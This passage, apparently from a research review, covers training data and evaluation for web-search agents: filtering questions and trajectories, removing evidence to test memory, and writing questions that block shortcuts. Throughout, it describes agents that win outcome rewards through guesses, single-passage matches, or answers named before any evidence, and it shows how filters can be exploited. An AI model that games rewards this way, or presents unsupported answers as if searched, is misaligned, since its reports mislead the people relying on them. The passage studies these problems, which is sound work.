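Sang and colleagues then scored 1,350 trajectories from five agents. The score depends on how well the evidence fits together, whether the question's conditions shaped the searches behind the answer, and how much the answer relies on prior knowledge. It predicted with 77.6% accuracy whether an answer was correct, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.2 after reading the whole trajectory. This suggests that better-supported searches more often lead to correct answers. But a score that predicted correctness perfectly could not identify correct answers from faulty searches, so the more interesting cases are where the score and the answer's correctness disagree.

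The team examined 100 such cases. In 68 of them, a well-organized search led to a wrong answer. One agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and Silk Sonic, then built a coherent search around this guess despite finding facts that contradicted it. The other 32 were correct answers with low scores. Many of these agents had searched more than they needed to, for example by repeating nearly identical queries, while a smaller group had relied on memory. The team selected these 32 as outliers from about 573 correct trajectories, so they don't show how common the problem is.

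Graphs like these can show only what appears in the trajectory. If an agent can produce the answer from memory and also has the right passages in its context, the software will attribute the answer to the passages.

*Demystifying Deep Search* makes the visible record of a search more informative by limiting what agents can find. Its benchmark, WebDetective, uses a copy of Wikipedia with certain names hidden, so that an agent can discover each entity on the intended route only by visiting the page before it. In the question about Kane Cornes's father, for example, the agent has to open the page about Cornes's brother to find the stepmother's name.

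An agent has enough knowledge if the pages it visited, together with the facts it can recall when asked separately, cover the whole route to the answer. The researchers also accept other routes. For example, one question asks which compilation album contains a certain song. The intended route goes through a single that included the song, but the band's list of recordings also gives the answer.

*Demystifying Deep Search* tested 25 models on 200 questions. All but one had enough knowledge for more questions than they answered correctly. GPT-5, for instance, had enough for 79% of the questions and answered 50.5% correctly. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had enough for only 16% but answered 24% correctly. It therefore gave at least 16 of its 48 correct answers without having all the facts on the route, whether from pages or from memory. Some of these answers may have been guesses, or the separate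 memory questions may have missed facts that the model could recall during the task.

For the other models, the averages don't show how many correct answers lacked support.

### Removing the evidence

Chandradevan and colleagues gave agents a search engine over 21 million Wikipedia passages and ran each question with and without the evidence. They used 300 bridge questions from HotpotQA and 257 questions from Natural Questions. In the runs without evidence, their software hid every passage from the gold articles, about 30 per question, along with any other passage that contained the answer. None of the 266,969 passages that agents saw in these runs contained the answer, so a correct answer had to come from memory or a guess.

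The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent | HotpotQA, with evidence | HotpotQA, without | Natural Questions, with evidence | Natural Questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 40.3 | 3.0 | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0 | 3.3 | 31.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 3.3 | 35.8 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.0 | 9.3 | 43.6 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.0 | 28.3 | 46.7 | 35.0 |
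| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3 | 41.3 | 54.1 | 41.6 |

An agent may get different questions right with and without the evidence, so these figures give only an upper limit on how many of its correct answers stayed correct without the evidence. On HotpotQA, that limit is 9 of 121 (7%) for Search-R1, 50% for Sonnet 5.5 and 71% for Opus 5.5.

Without the evidence, Search-R1 answered 97% of the HotpotQA questions incorrectly and never abstained, while Qwen3-32B abstained on 41%. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

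Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also rarely abstained, even when the tool reported finding nothing reliable, and still answered 29.7% and 43.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. An instruction to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer had more effect, reducing Opus 5.5's correct answers without the evidence from 41.3% to 29.0%. Its score with the evidence rose slightly, from 58.3% to 61.7%.

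Search-R1's 3% probably understates how often such an agent can answer HotpotQA questions from memory or by guessing. The 300 questions come from the 783 that passed the team's filters, out of an initial 5,918 bridge questions. The filters removed questions whose answers were yes or no, numbers, years, or found in many passages, which tend to be easier to guess or remember. The untrained 7B model that Jin and colleagues tested closed-book got 18.3% of HotpotQA right.

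Removing the evidence can also change how an agent behaves. An agent that knows the answer may fail to give it after a fruitless search, as the models in *LiveBrowseComp* often did. The scoring may also miss some correct answers because it looks for the exact words of the answer key.

The result shows how well Opus 5.5 can answer without the evidence. When given both gold passages, the model may still have used them, even on questions it could have answered from memory.

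The result doesn't show that Search-R1's searches were sound. An agent that copies "pygmy chimpanzee" from the bonobo passage without checking the reserve will also lose its answer when every passage with that name is removed. To tell this shortcut from a sound search, researchers would have to remove one gold passage at a time. The table shows what should happen to the four Lomako attempts if each agent repeats its method and uses no other knowledge.

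| Attempt | Without the reserve passage | Without the bonobo passage | Without any passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound two-step search | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Single-passage match | Answer kept | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Recall after an irrelevant search | Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer kept |
| Lucky guess from a list | Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer lost |

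Only the recalled answer remains correct in the last column, which is closest to what Chandradevan and colleagues did. The single-passage match differs from the sound search only when the reserve passage is missing. Tao and colleagues removed one hop's evidence at a time, but their models read passages that came with the question instead of searching for them.

Replacing a fact can show more clearly than deleting it whether an agent read its answer or remembered it. If the bonobo passage gave an invented former name, an agent that relied on the passage would report that name, while one that relied on memory would still answer "pygmy chimpanzee". The false passages that Yang, Zeng and Li added to a search engine worked similarly, and Search-R1 usually switched from its correct answer to the false one, although the true evidence was still available. Together with the removal test, this suggests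 that Search-R1 takes most of its answers from the text it retrieves but doesn't reliably check whether that text answers the question.

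## Which questions and trajectories should be filtered out before training?

A developer should first remove questions that have a wrong answer key or whose evidence the search engine can't return, because the reward for these questions doesn't favor sound searching. Removing questions that the model can answer without searching also makes sense, but the usual tests miss many guessable questions and discard some useful ones. No published experiment seems to have trained the same search agent with and without such a test. The evidence is better for filtering the trajectories that an agent learns to imitate.

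*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering as a series of gates, and a question must pass every one. If each of five gates independently discards 10% of the good questions, only 59% of them remain. The table lists five filters in the order a developer might apply them.

| Filter | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
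| Answer key | Rewards for wrong answers | Every shortcut to a right answer |
| Evidence | Questions that a search can't settle | Shortcuts past evidence that is available |
| Closed-book | Answers recalled in full, and easy guesses | Recall of one fact out of two; single-passage matches |
| One retrieval | Answers found by searching with the question's own words | Single-passage matches that take a better query |
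| Difficulty | Questions the agent always or never gets right | Any shortcut that works some of the time |

### Wrong keys and missing evidence

A wrong answer key can reward the worse search. One question in BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese benchmark similar to BrowseComp, depends on the second marriage of Sansa Stark, a character in *Game of Thrones*. *Iris* (Liu, Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the key is "Lannister", although she marries Tyrion Lannister first and Ramsay Bolton second. If this were a training question, an agent that found both marriages would score 0 and one that stopped at the first would score 1.

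The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a way to find such keys. The developers made several attempts at each question and noted any repeated answer that differed from the key. A model then compared this answer with the key. They dropped the question if the model judged the other answer better, if neither answer fitted the question, or if both did. They also dropped questions on which the grading model was inconsistent. The comparison can fail when most attempts contain the same plausible mistake, because the judging model may make it too. The developers then drop a hard question that had a correct key.

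Zhao and colleagues also removed questions that relied on pages missing from their search provider's index or blocked by a CAPTCHA. Removing these questions improved all four of their agents. The *Iris* team instead checked whether a model could answer each question when given the evidence directly. This can catch a wrong or ambiguous answer key, but it can't show whether the agent's search engine will find the evidence.

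### Questions the model can answer without searching

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a strict closed-book filter in *DeepResearcher*. They sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, and dropped the question if any of the ten contained the correct answer. Their final training set had 80,000 questions, three-quarters of them from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

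If each sample is independently right with probability p, the filter removes the question with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Arya (2026), in *RECON*, used a more lenient rule for a benchmark about long, invented case files. Three models tried each question without seeing the file, and Arya removed the question if at least two were right. If each model is independently right with probability p, a question is removed with probability 3p² − 2p³.

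| Chance of a right answer per attempt | Removed if any of ten samples is right | Removed if two of three models are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.03% |

Arya's rule removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. The cases were invented for the benchmark, so the models can't have remembered these answers and must have guessed them. Some of the 190 may be no easier to guess than the questions that stayed. The rule would remove 16% of four-option multiple-choice questions through blind guessing alone.

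Other teams' criteria fall between these two or are less precise. Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*, removed only questions that models could reliably answer without tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes dropping questions that a model could answer without search, but does not specify how many attempts the model was given.

Even the ten-sample rule lets some guessable questions through. A question with p = 0.05 has a 60% chance of passing. Zheng and colleagues' agent then makes 16 attempts at it in training. If it guesses every time, there is a 56% chance that at least one guess is right. So there is about a one-in-three chance that the question passes the filter and then rewards a guess the first time it is used. For any p, this chance is

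(1 − p)¹⁰ × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁶]

It peaks at 34% when p is about 0.06, because questions that are easier to guess seldom pass the filter and guesses at harder ones are seldom correct.

The same rule also discards useful questions. Suppose the answer is one of 20 countries and the model picks one at random, so p is again 0.05. The filter removes 40% of such questions. But if searching finds the answer 60% of the time, guesses will usually score below the group's average, and training will discourage them. Guessing is a problem only if searching succeeds less than 5% of the time, perhaps because the evidence is very hard to find. Comparing each question's closed-book success rate with its success rate with search would therefore be better than applying the same cutoff to every question. Zheng and colleagues' rule may also remove a question because the model merely mentioned the right answer, for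 example in a list of possible animals.

The filter can also leave yes/no questions with mostly the same answer. Suppose a model that doesn't know the answers says "yes" 90% of the time. The ten-sample rule will remove almost every question whose correct answer is "yes", but keep 35% of those whose correct answer is "no". An agent could then get nearly all of the remaining yes/no questions right by always answering "no", which is an easier shortcut than the one the filter was meant to remove.

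Removing whole types of question avoids this. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, dropped all yes/no and true/false questions, though their reason was that their scoring program could mistake "not true" for "true". For math and science, Beam's developers dropped questions with only a few possible answers and those whose answers were unusually common in the whole set, such as 0, 1 and π. The drawback of removing whole types is losing useful questions, since some yes/no questions do require two passages.

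A perfect closed-book filter would still leave questions for which the model knows only one of the two facts. In the earlier example of a model that knows each fact with probability 0.4, the filter would raise the share of these questions from 48% to 57%.

### Questions that one search can answer

Jiang and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer after a single search. In their system, one model learns to search and a second model, which doesn't change, writes the answer. Before training, they searched Wikipedia with the text of each question and gave the second model the top three passages. If it answered correctly, they dropped the question. They also dropped yes/no questions, and the two filters together reduced a mix of HotpotQA and Natural Questions from 169,615 questions to 70,286. Much of the reduction probably came from Natural Questions, where most questions need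 only one passage.

The reward is the agent's improvement in accuracy over a single search. The filter keeps only questions on which the single search fails, so the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is therefore still an outcome reward, but the filter stops the agent from earning it with the single search.

The filter overlaps with a closed-book test because the second model can also answer from memory. It should also remove questions whose wording leads straight to the answer, like the one about the football award that Kasper Schmeichel's father won in 1992. The Lomako question would probably pass because its wording doesn't lead straight to the bonobo passage, but an agent that wrote a better query could still answer it from that passage alone.

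Some of the discarded questions can be answered with one search without taking a shortcut. For example, if a question asks which of two people is older, one search may return both birth dates, which properly support the answer. These questions could have taught an agent when one search is enough.

### Questions that are too easy or too hard

Under GRPO, a question has no effect on the model if all the attempts at it are right or all are wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a filter that removes such questions after a trial run on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. This saves computing time but doesn't prevent the agent from learning shortcuts, since the discarded questions wouldn't have taught it any.

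A difficulty filter can't replace a check for missing evidence. Of the questions with missing evidence in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it would have kept the 866 that influenced the agent and removed only those that didn't. *To Answer or to Abstain* also relied on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so its 5,000 training questions may well include some with missing evidence.

Beam's developers compared a strong model with a weak one. They kept a question if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher, or if the weak model never succeeded. They reasoned that when the weak model does better, the answer key is often wrong but plausible. A gap of 12.5 points is only one extra right answer in eight attempts. If both models guessed at random on a yes/no question eight times, the strong one would be ahead by at least one answer 40% of the time. The strong model may also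 do better because it remembers more. A broken question that neither model can answer would pass, so this filter depends on the earlier ones to remove such questions.

### Filters go out of date

The result of a closed-book test applies only to the model tested. GPT-5 can answer far more of MuSiQue from memory than the untrained 7B Qwen2.5 model can, so a set filtered with the smaller model would still contain many questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching.

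Zheng and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing the model they were going to train. Some questions that pass the filter may still become answerable without searching as training changes the model. Jin and colleagues' 7B model, for example, got better at answering HotpotQA questions closed-book when they trained it without search.

Difficulty can change even faster. During Beam's training, the share of its competitive coding problems that the model could reliably solve rose from about 10% to about 70%. The developers also found that the search questions they had generated with a method called InfoSeek were largely too easy by the end.

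A developer can repeat the tests during training. A difficulty test needs no extra attempts, since the agent's success rate on each question is already known. Repeating a closed-book test takes more compute, because the agent has to try the questions again without search.

### Do the question filters help?

The closest thing to a test of the one-retrieval filter is *s3*'s performance after training on only about 2,400 examples. With Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers, its searcher averaged 58.9% on six datasets, compared with 57.8% for Search-R1's, but scored lower on MuSiQue (26.2% against 29.3%). These results don't show whether filtering helped, because the two systems were trained in different ways and Jiang and colleagues' main ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, don't test the filter.

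Two other experiments compared different kinds of question. Lu and colleagues further trained one model with reinforcement learning on either HotpotQA or their own, harder questions. Training on HotpotQA brought only small gains and didn't change how much the agent searched, while training on the harder questions brought large gains and more searching. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) removed safeguards against shortcuts from its question-writing process. The trained agent's score on BrowseComp fell from 61.9% to 58.1% with some safeguards removed, and to 54.9% with more removed. Both results suggest that questions with easy shortcuts make poor training data, but they don't show that a closed-book filter can pick out the good questions from a mixed set.

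### Trajectories to imitate

Many developers also train agents by imitation. They have a strong model attempt each question, keep the trajectories that end in a correct answer, and train the agent to reproduce them. Some of these trajectories will be lucky guesses. If half of the attempts are sound searches that succeed 60% of the time, and half are guesses that succeed 20% of the time, a quarter of the trajectories kept will be guesses. Even the sound ones may contain mistakes or wasted steps, which the agent will also learn.

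*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026; not the group that proved the theorem about outcome rewards) tested a stricter rule. Each query must have a necessary purpose, retrieve the information it was meant to find, and not return too many documents that the agent has already seen. In one example, an agent needs the birth date of an actor called Kevin McCarthy. The query "Kevin McCarthy birth date" finds a politician with the same name, while adding "actor" finds the right person.

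The team kept only correct trajectories in which every query passed, which cut the training data to 60% of its original size. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on this set averaged 31.7% exact match on four multi-hop datasets, compared with 28.7% when trained on all the correct trajectories, and it scored higher on each dataset. This is direct evidence that a correct answer alone is a poor reason to train on a trajectory.

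Discarding every trajectory with a flaw is impractical when trajectories are long. If each step has a 5% chance of being flawed, 60% of ten-step trajectories have no flaws, but only 0.6% of hundred-step ones do. *Iris* and *Traverse* therefore keep the trajectory and exclude only the flawed turns from the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In simplified form, the loss for one trajectory is

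loss = −Σ mₜ log π(uₜ | everything before turn t)

Here uₜ is what the agent wrote at turn t, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to that text, and mₜ is 0 for a flawed turn and 1 for any other. Reducing the loss makes the good turns more probable. A flawed turn adds nothing to the loss, but the model still reads it as context for later turns. For example, if the strong model first searches for gorilla reserves and then corrects itself by looking up Lomako, the agent learns to make the correction but isn't trained to make the first search.

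The two teams identified flawed turns differently. For *Iris*, a language model wrote open-ended critiques of a sample of trajectories, and the team turned the recurring criticisms into a checklist. A judge then used the checklist to decide which turns to exclude, given the question, the correct answer and a few neighboring turns. It could exclude at most 10% of the turns in a trajectory. Ma and colleagues excluded turns with malformed tool calls, and turns in which the agent summarized its notes and cleared its context too early or after it had already found the answer.

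These methods may miss the errors that matter most for faulty searches. The two papers' examples of flawed turns are mostly wasteful or malformed actions. But Wang and colleagues traced agents' claims and found errors far more often in choosing between candidates and writing the final answer than in retrieving information. A judge that sees only a few neighboring turns may not notice that an answer has no support earlier in the trajectory. Beam's developers used a more relevant check on their general tool-use examples, having a judge verify that the facts an agent reported came from its tools' output.

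Neither *Iris* nor *Traverse* reports a comparison of training with and without the excluded turns, so how much this helps is unknown.

*Iris* also reuses trajectories from reinforcement learning. Between rounds, it selects questions that the agent got right at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. For each question, the agent imitates its shortest correct attempt with at least a set number of tool calls. This minimum is meant to exclude lucky answers, but it doesn't depend on what the searches found. Suppose one attempt reaches the answer through 30 sound searches and another guesses it after 12 irrelevant ones. With a minimum of ten, both qualify, and the agent will imitate the second because it is shorter.

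## How can questions be written so that every fact is needed?

A question that mentions several facts may still be answerable without all of them, so the writer has to find and remove these shortcuts. In the most direct test of this approach, a program rewarded questions only if all the evidence together pointed to the answer more strongly than any shortcut did. Agents trained on these questions with outcome rewards scored 1.7 to 9.5 points higher on multi-hop datasets than agents trained on questions rewarded for being difficult. The test measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the agents' searches became sounder.

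### Joining questions that depend on each other

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to prevent the disconnected reasoning they had found in HotpotQA. Suppose a model answers each single-hop question in a chain correctly with probability p, and can answer the last one without the earlier answers with probability r. Following all k steps then succeeds with probability pᵏ, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability r. The full chain is the better strategy only if

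r < pᵏ

Adding hops makes this condition harder to meet. If each hop succeeds with probability p = 0.9, following the chain succeeds 81% of the time with two hops but only 66% with four. If the model can answer the last step on its own 70% of the time, this shortcut is less accurate than following the chain in a two-hop question but more accurate in a four-hop question. An outcome reward can therefore favor the shortcut in longer questions, unless the writer checks every link.

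MuSiQue's developers checked the links as follows:

1. Collect single-hop questions from five datasets, and drop any that none of five trained models can answer, since the key may be wrong.
2. Pair two questions if the first answer is a name that appears in the second question. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). The two must come from different passages, and the second answer can't appear in the first question.
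3. Give trained models the first question without a passage, and keep it if their average F1 is below 0.5.
4. Blank out the name in the second question ("Who succeeded ___?") and supply its gold passage with nine distractors. Keep the question if the models' average F1 is at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if they also had trouble picking out the gold passage.

Only 26.5% of the second questions passed the last test, so without it most of the joined questions would have had a shortcut. The team later trained new models on MuSiQue and repeated the test on its validation questions. This time 79.0% passed, so about a fifth still had a shortcut that a model could learn.

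A model that could read only one passage scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. Part of this drop probably reflects MuSiQue's general difficulty, because models that could read every passage also scored poorly on it. The best of them scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, where people scored 78.0, and 79.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where people scored 83.2.

The memory test in step 3 also covers only the first question in each pair, so a search agent could look up Namibia's first president and then name his successor from memory.

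### Difficult questions that need only one passage

Newer systems generate training questions continuously, and many aim to make them difficult. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of one language model. The first copy receives a seed passage, can search for more, and writes a question with an answer and a label of one to four hops. The second copy learns to answer these questions by searching, with an outcome reward.

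The writer's reward depends on how often the second copy succeeds. If k of n attempts are correct, the reward (apart from a bonus for correct formatting) is

(n − k) / (n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

When the agent attempts a question five times, the question scores 1 for one correct answer, 0.25 for four, and 0 for none or five.

This rewards questions that are hard but possible, whether or not they require evidence. If each of the five attempts is right with probability p, independently of the others, the average reward is

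1.25 × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵]

A yes/no question that the agent answers by tossing a coin earns 0.59 on average. The highest possible average is 0.67, when p is about one-third, so a question answered by guessing can earn nearly as much as a well-made one. The hop label doesn't prevent this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the label is accurate.

In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this system with two small models and examined 33,923 questions from each. The table covers only questions labeled as having two or more hops.

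| Model that wrote the questions | Questions labeled multi-hop | Written without any search | Answer appears in the seed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20,201 | 99.995% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20,321 | 84.73% | 83.9% |

The first model used search for only one of its 20,201 supposedly multi-hop questions. A typical question, labeled as four hops, asks which beach an Australian battalion first landed on during the invasion of Lae. The seed passage states that it came ashore on Red Beach.

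The question writer didn't search, and had only the seed passage and its own memory to work from. It would have had no need to search if it already had a passage for every hop. Finding the answer in the seed passage doesn't prove that the passage is enough to answer the question, so Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 of the multi-hop questions with their seed passages. It answered 81 correctly.

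These reproductions come from a competing team, and larger models might search more. But the original results are consistent with the audit. The 3-billion-parameter agent that Yue and colleagues trained scored higher than Search-R1 on all three single-hop datasets and lower on all four multi-hop ones.

### A reward for needing the evidence

Dr. Free changes both the writer's source material and its reward. The writer receives a chain of one to three linked facts from Wikidata, with a Wikipedia passage for each entity. The team kept only chains whose relations have one answer or nearly one, such as a book's author. It also checked that the search engine could get from each entity to the next. This check should avoid much of the missing evidence that Zhao and colleagues found in the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

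To score a multi-hop question, a separate copy of the model reads it with different passages. Each time, the program records how probable the model considers the correct answer. This is the log-likelihood ℓ, averaged over the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program compares the full evidence with four kinds of shortcut:

- no passage at all
- the seed passage, which describes the first entity in the chain
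- the results of one search with the question's own words
- each of the other passages in the chain, alone

The gain is then

g = ℓ(answer, given all the evidence) − the highest ℓ(answer, given any shortcut)

A negative gain earns no reward. Positive gains are rewarded on a scale that levels off at 3, if the question passes some format checks and its answer appears in a passage other than the seed.

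In one case, the chain starts at Lake Ontario and the answer is "Saint Lawrence". The table shows the log-likelihoods relative to the full evidence.

| What the model reads | Log-likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|
| All the evidence | 0 |
| Best shortcut other than the seed passage | −1.422 |
| Seed passage alone | +0.953 |

If the comparison left out the seed passage, the gain would be +1.422. The full evidence would seem to make each token of the answer about four times as probable as the best shortcut does, and the question would get a reward of 1.32. With the seed passage included, the gain falls to −0.953 and the question gets no reward, because the model was more confident in the answer with only the seed passage than with all the evidence. Extra passages can lower confidence, perhaps by giving the model more names to choose from.

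The gain can be large even when the evidence isn't enough to answer the question. If the full evidence raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, the gain is 4.6. If the full evidence for another question raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the gain is only 1.5, although that question is clearly better.

The reward may also be low for good questions. The Lomako question would probably score poorly because the bonobo passage alone suggests the answer, even though an agent normally has to look up the reserve to find that passage. The reward therefore favors questions whose last passage contains several possible answers. Such questions are harder to find, but they should discourage an agent from copying the first name that fits.

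### Did the chains or the reward make the difference?

Qian and colleagues trained agents from five base models. The agents' average exact-match scores on four multi-hop datasets were between 1.7 points (Qwen3-4B) and 9.5 points (Qwen2.5-3B) higher than with Dr. Zero. The small Bamboogle dataset makes up a quarter of each average, and for a Llama model it accounted for 4.6 of the 6.0 points gained.

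The team also changed the chains and the reward separately, using Qwen2.5-3B. The averages below are calculated from its published scores, in percent.

| What the writer works from | What its reward measures | Four multi-hop datasets | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed passage and its own searches (Dr. Zero) | Difficulty | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| Seed passage and its own searches | Need for evidence | 26.9 | 33.5 |
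| Chains with passages | Difficulty | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| Chains with passages | Need for evidence (Dr. Free) | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Chains with passages | No training of the writer | 20.0 | 30.6 |

Changing either the chains or the reward adds nearly five points on the multi-hop datasets, and changing both adds 9.5, so the two contribute about equally. Chains alone aren't enough, since the untrained writer's questions produced the worst agent. Rewarding both difficulty and need for evidence gave 26.7 on those datasets, no better than rewarding difficulty alone. The top row comes from the original Dr. Zero paper, which used a different mix of hops, so comparisons with it are less exact.

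Leaving any one of three shortcuts out of the reward brought the average over seven datasets below the 34.3% for the plain difficulty reward. The average fell from 37.5% to 31.6% without the seed-passage comparison, to 32.1% without the single-passage comparisons, and to 33.0% without the closed-book one. The writer may have learned to produce questions with whichever shortcut the reward no longer measured. Omitting the single search lowered the average less, to 36.0%.

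GPT-4o then tried to answer 100 multi-hop questions from each generator by each shortcut. The figures are the percentage it answered correctly.

| Generator | No passage | Seed passage | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17 | 81 | 65 | 88 |
| Chains with a difficulty reward | 48 | 20 | 45 | 51 |
| Dr. Free | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

With the difficulty reward, moving to chains reduced the single-passage shortcuts but nearly tripled the share of questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory or by guessing. Dr. Free's figures are low for every shortcut, but newer models would probably remember more of the answers. The test also had no run with all the evidence, so some questions may have gone unanswered with every shortcut because they were badly written. One of the paper's sample questions is "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?", with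 the answer "Walker family". Another asks for the high-speed rail line at the station where Japan's Ōfunato Line ends, and an article about that station could well mention both lines.

Dr. Free's agents also did better than Search-R1's, which were trained with the same kind of outcome reward but on human-written questions. On the four multi-hop datasets, Dr. Free's agents scored 31.5% to Search-R1's 25.3% with 3 billion parameters, and 34.1% to 32.5% with 7 billion. Some of this lead may come from checking that the search engine could find the evidence, rather than from removing shortcuts.

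### The cheapest route to an answer

BrowseComp-style questions combine many vague clues, so they allow more shortcuts than a fixed list can cover. *FORT-Searcher* addresses this by considering how few searches could be enough to answer a question. Its method for writing questions is called FORT.

The analysis imagines an agent that has no prior knowledge of the topic and never guesses. It can search only for names and details that appear in the question or in earlier results. It answers once it has confirmed a set of clues P that only one answer fits, and P need not include every clue. If D is the average number of searches in its successful attempts, then

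D ≥ Q* ≥ min over P of max{M(P), dep(P)}

Here Q* is the number of searches on the shortest route to the answer. M(P) is the fewest searches that could return evidence for every clue in P if the agent knew all the names in advance. The dependency depth, dep(P), is the number of searches that must run in sequence because each needs a name from the one before.

Any successful attempt follows some route to the answer, so it takes at least as many searches as the shortest route. Every route must collect the evidence and complete its longest sequence of dependent searches, so it takes at least as many searches as either task alone requires.

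| Question | M(P) | dep(P) | Fewest searches possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lomako question, if each search returns one passage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three clues on three pages, with every name given in the question | 3 | 1 | at least 3 |
| One page confirms every clue, but finding its title takes two earlier searches | 1 | 3 | at least 3 |
| Twenty clues, one of which leads straight to a page that settles the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

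The last row shows why adding clues doesn't necessarily make a question harder to shortcut. The minimum is taken over every set of clues that identifies the answer, so one clue that is too specific can make the other 19 unnecessary. A real agent may not notice the shortcut, or it may go below the minimum by remembering the answer.

*FORT-Searcher* identifies four ways in which a question can become too cheap, and gives an example of each.

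| Risk | Example | How FORT limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One page supports several clues | A search for a Samoan holding company with roots in the hotel trade returns a snippet that names Grey Investment Group and confirms several clues | Takes facts from different sources, and derives new facts by combining them |
| One clue is too specific | Four clues describe a year, but a search for the first regular color broadcast already suggests 1951 | Prefers facts that fit many candidates |
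| The question contains searchable names, numbers or phrases | A union leader's remark that people "want to work, not protest" leads to Jack Munro | Leaves out the names of intermediate entities and makes exact values vaguer |
| The agent already knows the answer | The agent suggests Cleopatra before its first search | Starts from obscure entities, preferably without an English Wikipedia page |

A question can use a derived fact, such as the age difference between a scientist and their adviser when their birth years are on separate pages. The difference itself probably appears on neither page. FORT also avoids facts that are too specific. For Marie Curie, it would use the fact that she worked at a French university rather than that she won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. A question might also replace the year 1863 with "the second half of the nineteenth century". A language model judges which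 facts are too specific, since nobody can count all the people who fit a clue.

A strong agent then tries to answer each draft question. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 searches, FORT rewrites the clues that made the question easy. If it fails, FORT makes the vaguest clues more precise. One round of rewriting fixed 70% of the easy drafts and made 40% of the unsolved ones solvable. FORT doesn't use the 30-search threshold to exclude questions from the final set, so some of the easy ones may remain.

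### When the answer first appears

Nobody can calculate the cheapest route on the open web, so *FORT-Searcher* looks for signs of shortcuts in successful trajectories. The answer hit time is the first round in which the correct answer appears, either in the search results or in the agent's own text:

T_hit = min(T_results, T_agent)

The answer-before-evidence indicator is 1 if the agent names the answer before any search result contains it, and 0 otherwise. Three people checked 200 trajectories without seeing the indicator. They found that the agent had named the answer first in 89 of the 100 trajectories marked 1 and in 3 of the 100 marked 0.

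These measures can reveal shortcuts that counting searches does not. On 200 questions from the OpenSeeker training set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful attempts took 50.2 searches on average. But the answer first appeared at about round 2.5, so most of the searching must have come afterward. In 20% of the attempts, the agent named the answer before finding it. A rule that keeps only trajectories with many searches, like the one *Iris* uses to exclude lucky answers, would not remove these attempts.

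An answer that appears early doesn't make a search faulty, since the agent may confirm it later or may not have noticed it in the results. Hit time also correlates only weakly with the number of dependent searches before the answer (0.31 and 0.36 in two samples).

The results depend on the agent as well as the questions. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, the OpenSeeker questions on average took 84.7 searches, and the answer appeared at round 9.3. In 31.9% of successful attempts, the agent named the answer before it appeared.

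The team also removed three of FORT's controls, one at a time, and ran an agent on 3,000 questions from each version.

| Version | Questions solved | Searches | Round in which the answer appears | Answer named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without obscure starting entities | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |
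| Without vaguer names and values | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |

Vaguer wording had the largest effect on when the answer appeared. No control did much to stop the agent from naming the answer first. With all the controls in place, it still did so in about one in eight successful attempts.

### Checking the structure and hiding the names

Some shortcuts are visible in a question's structure. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the two Wang groups cited earlier) turns each draft question into a graph of entities, sets and attributes. The graph has three types of edge: a projection follows a relation, such as from an award to its winners; an intersection keeps what two sets share; and a complement keeps what is outside a set.

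A program then checks the graph for isolated parts, which mean that a clue contributes nothing to the answer, and for paths that let an agent skip the intended steps. A language model uses the results to suggest changes, and the cycle runs at least five times.

The check needs no trial searches, but it can find only shortcuts that are part of the question's logic. The Lomako question would pass, since its graph is a single path from the reserve to the bonobo to the former name. The graph doesn't show that a reader might find the bonobo passage without the reserve, or that one web page might contain both facts.

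Wang and colleagues used the method to build a benchmark of 800 questions whose answers are based on events from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions with search tools and 9.0% without them.

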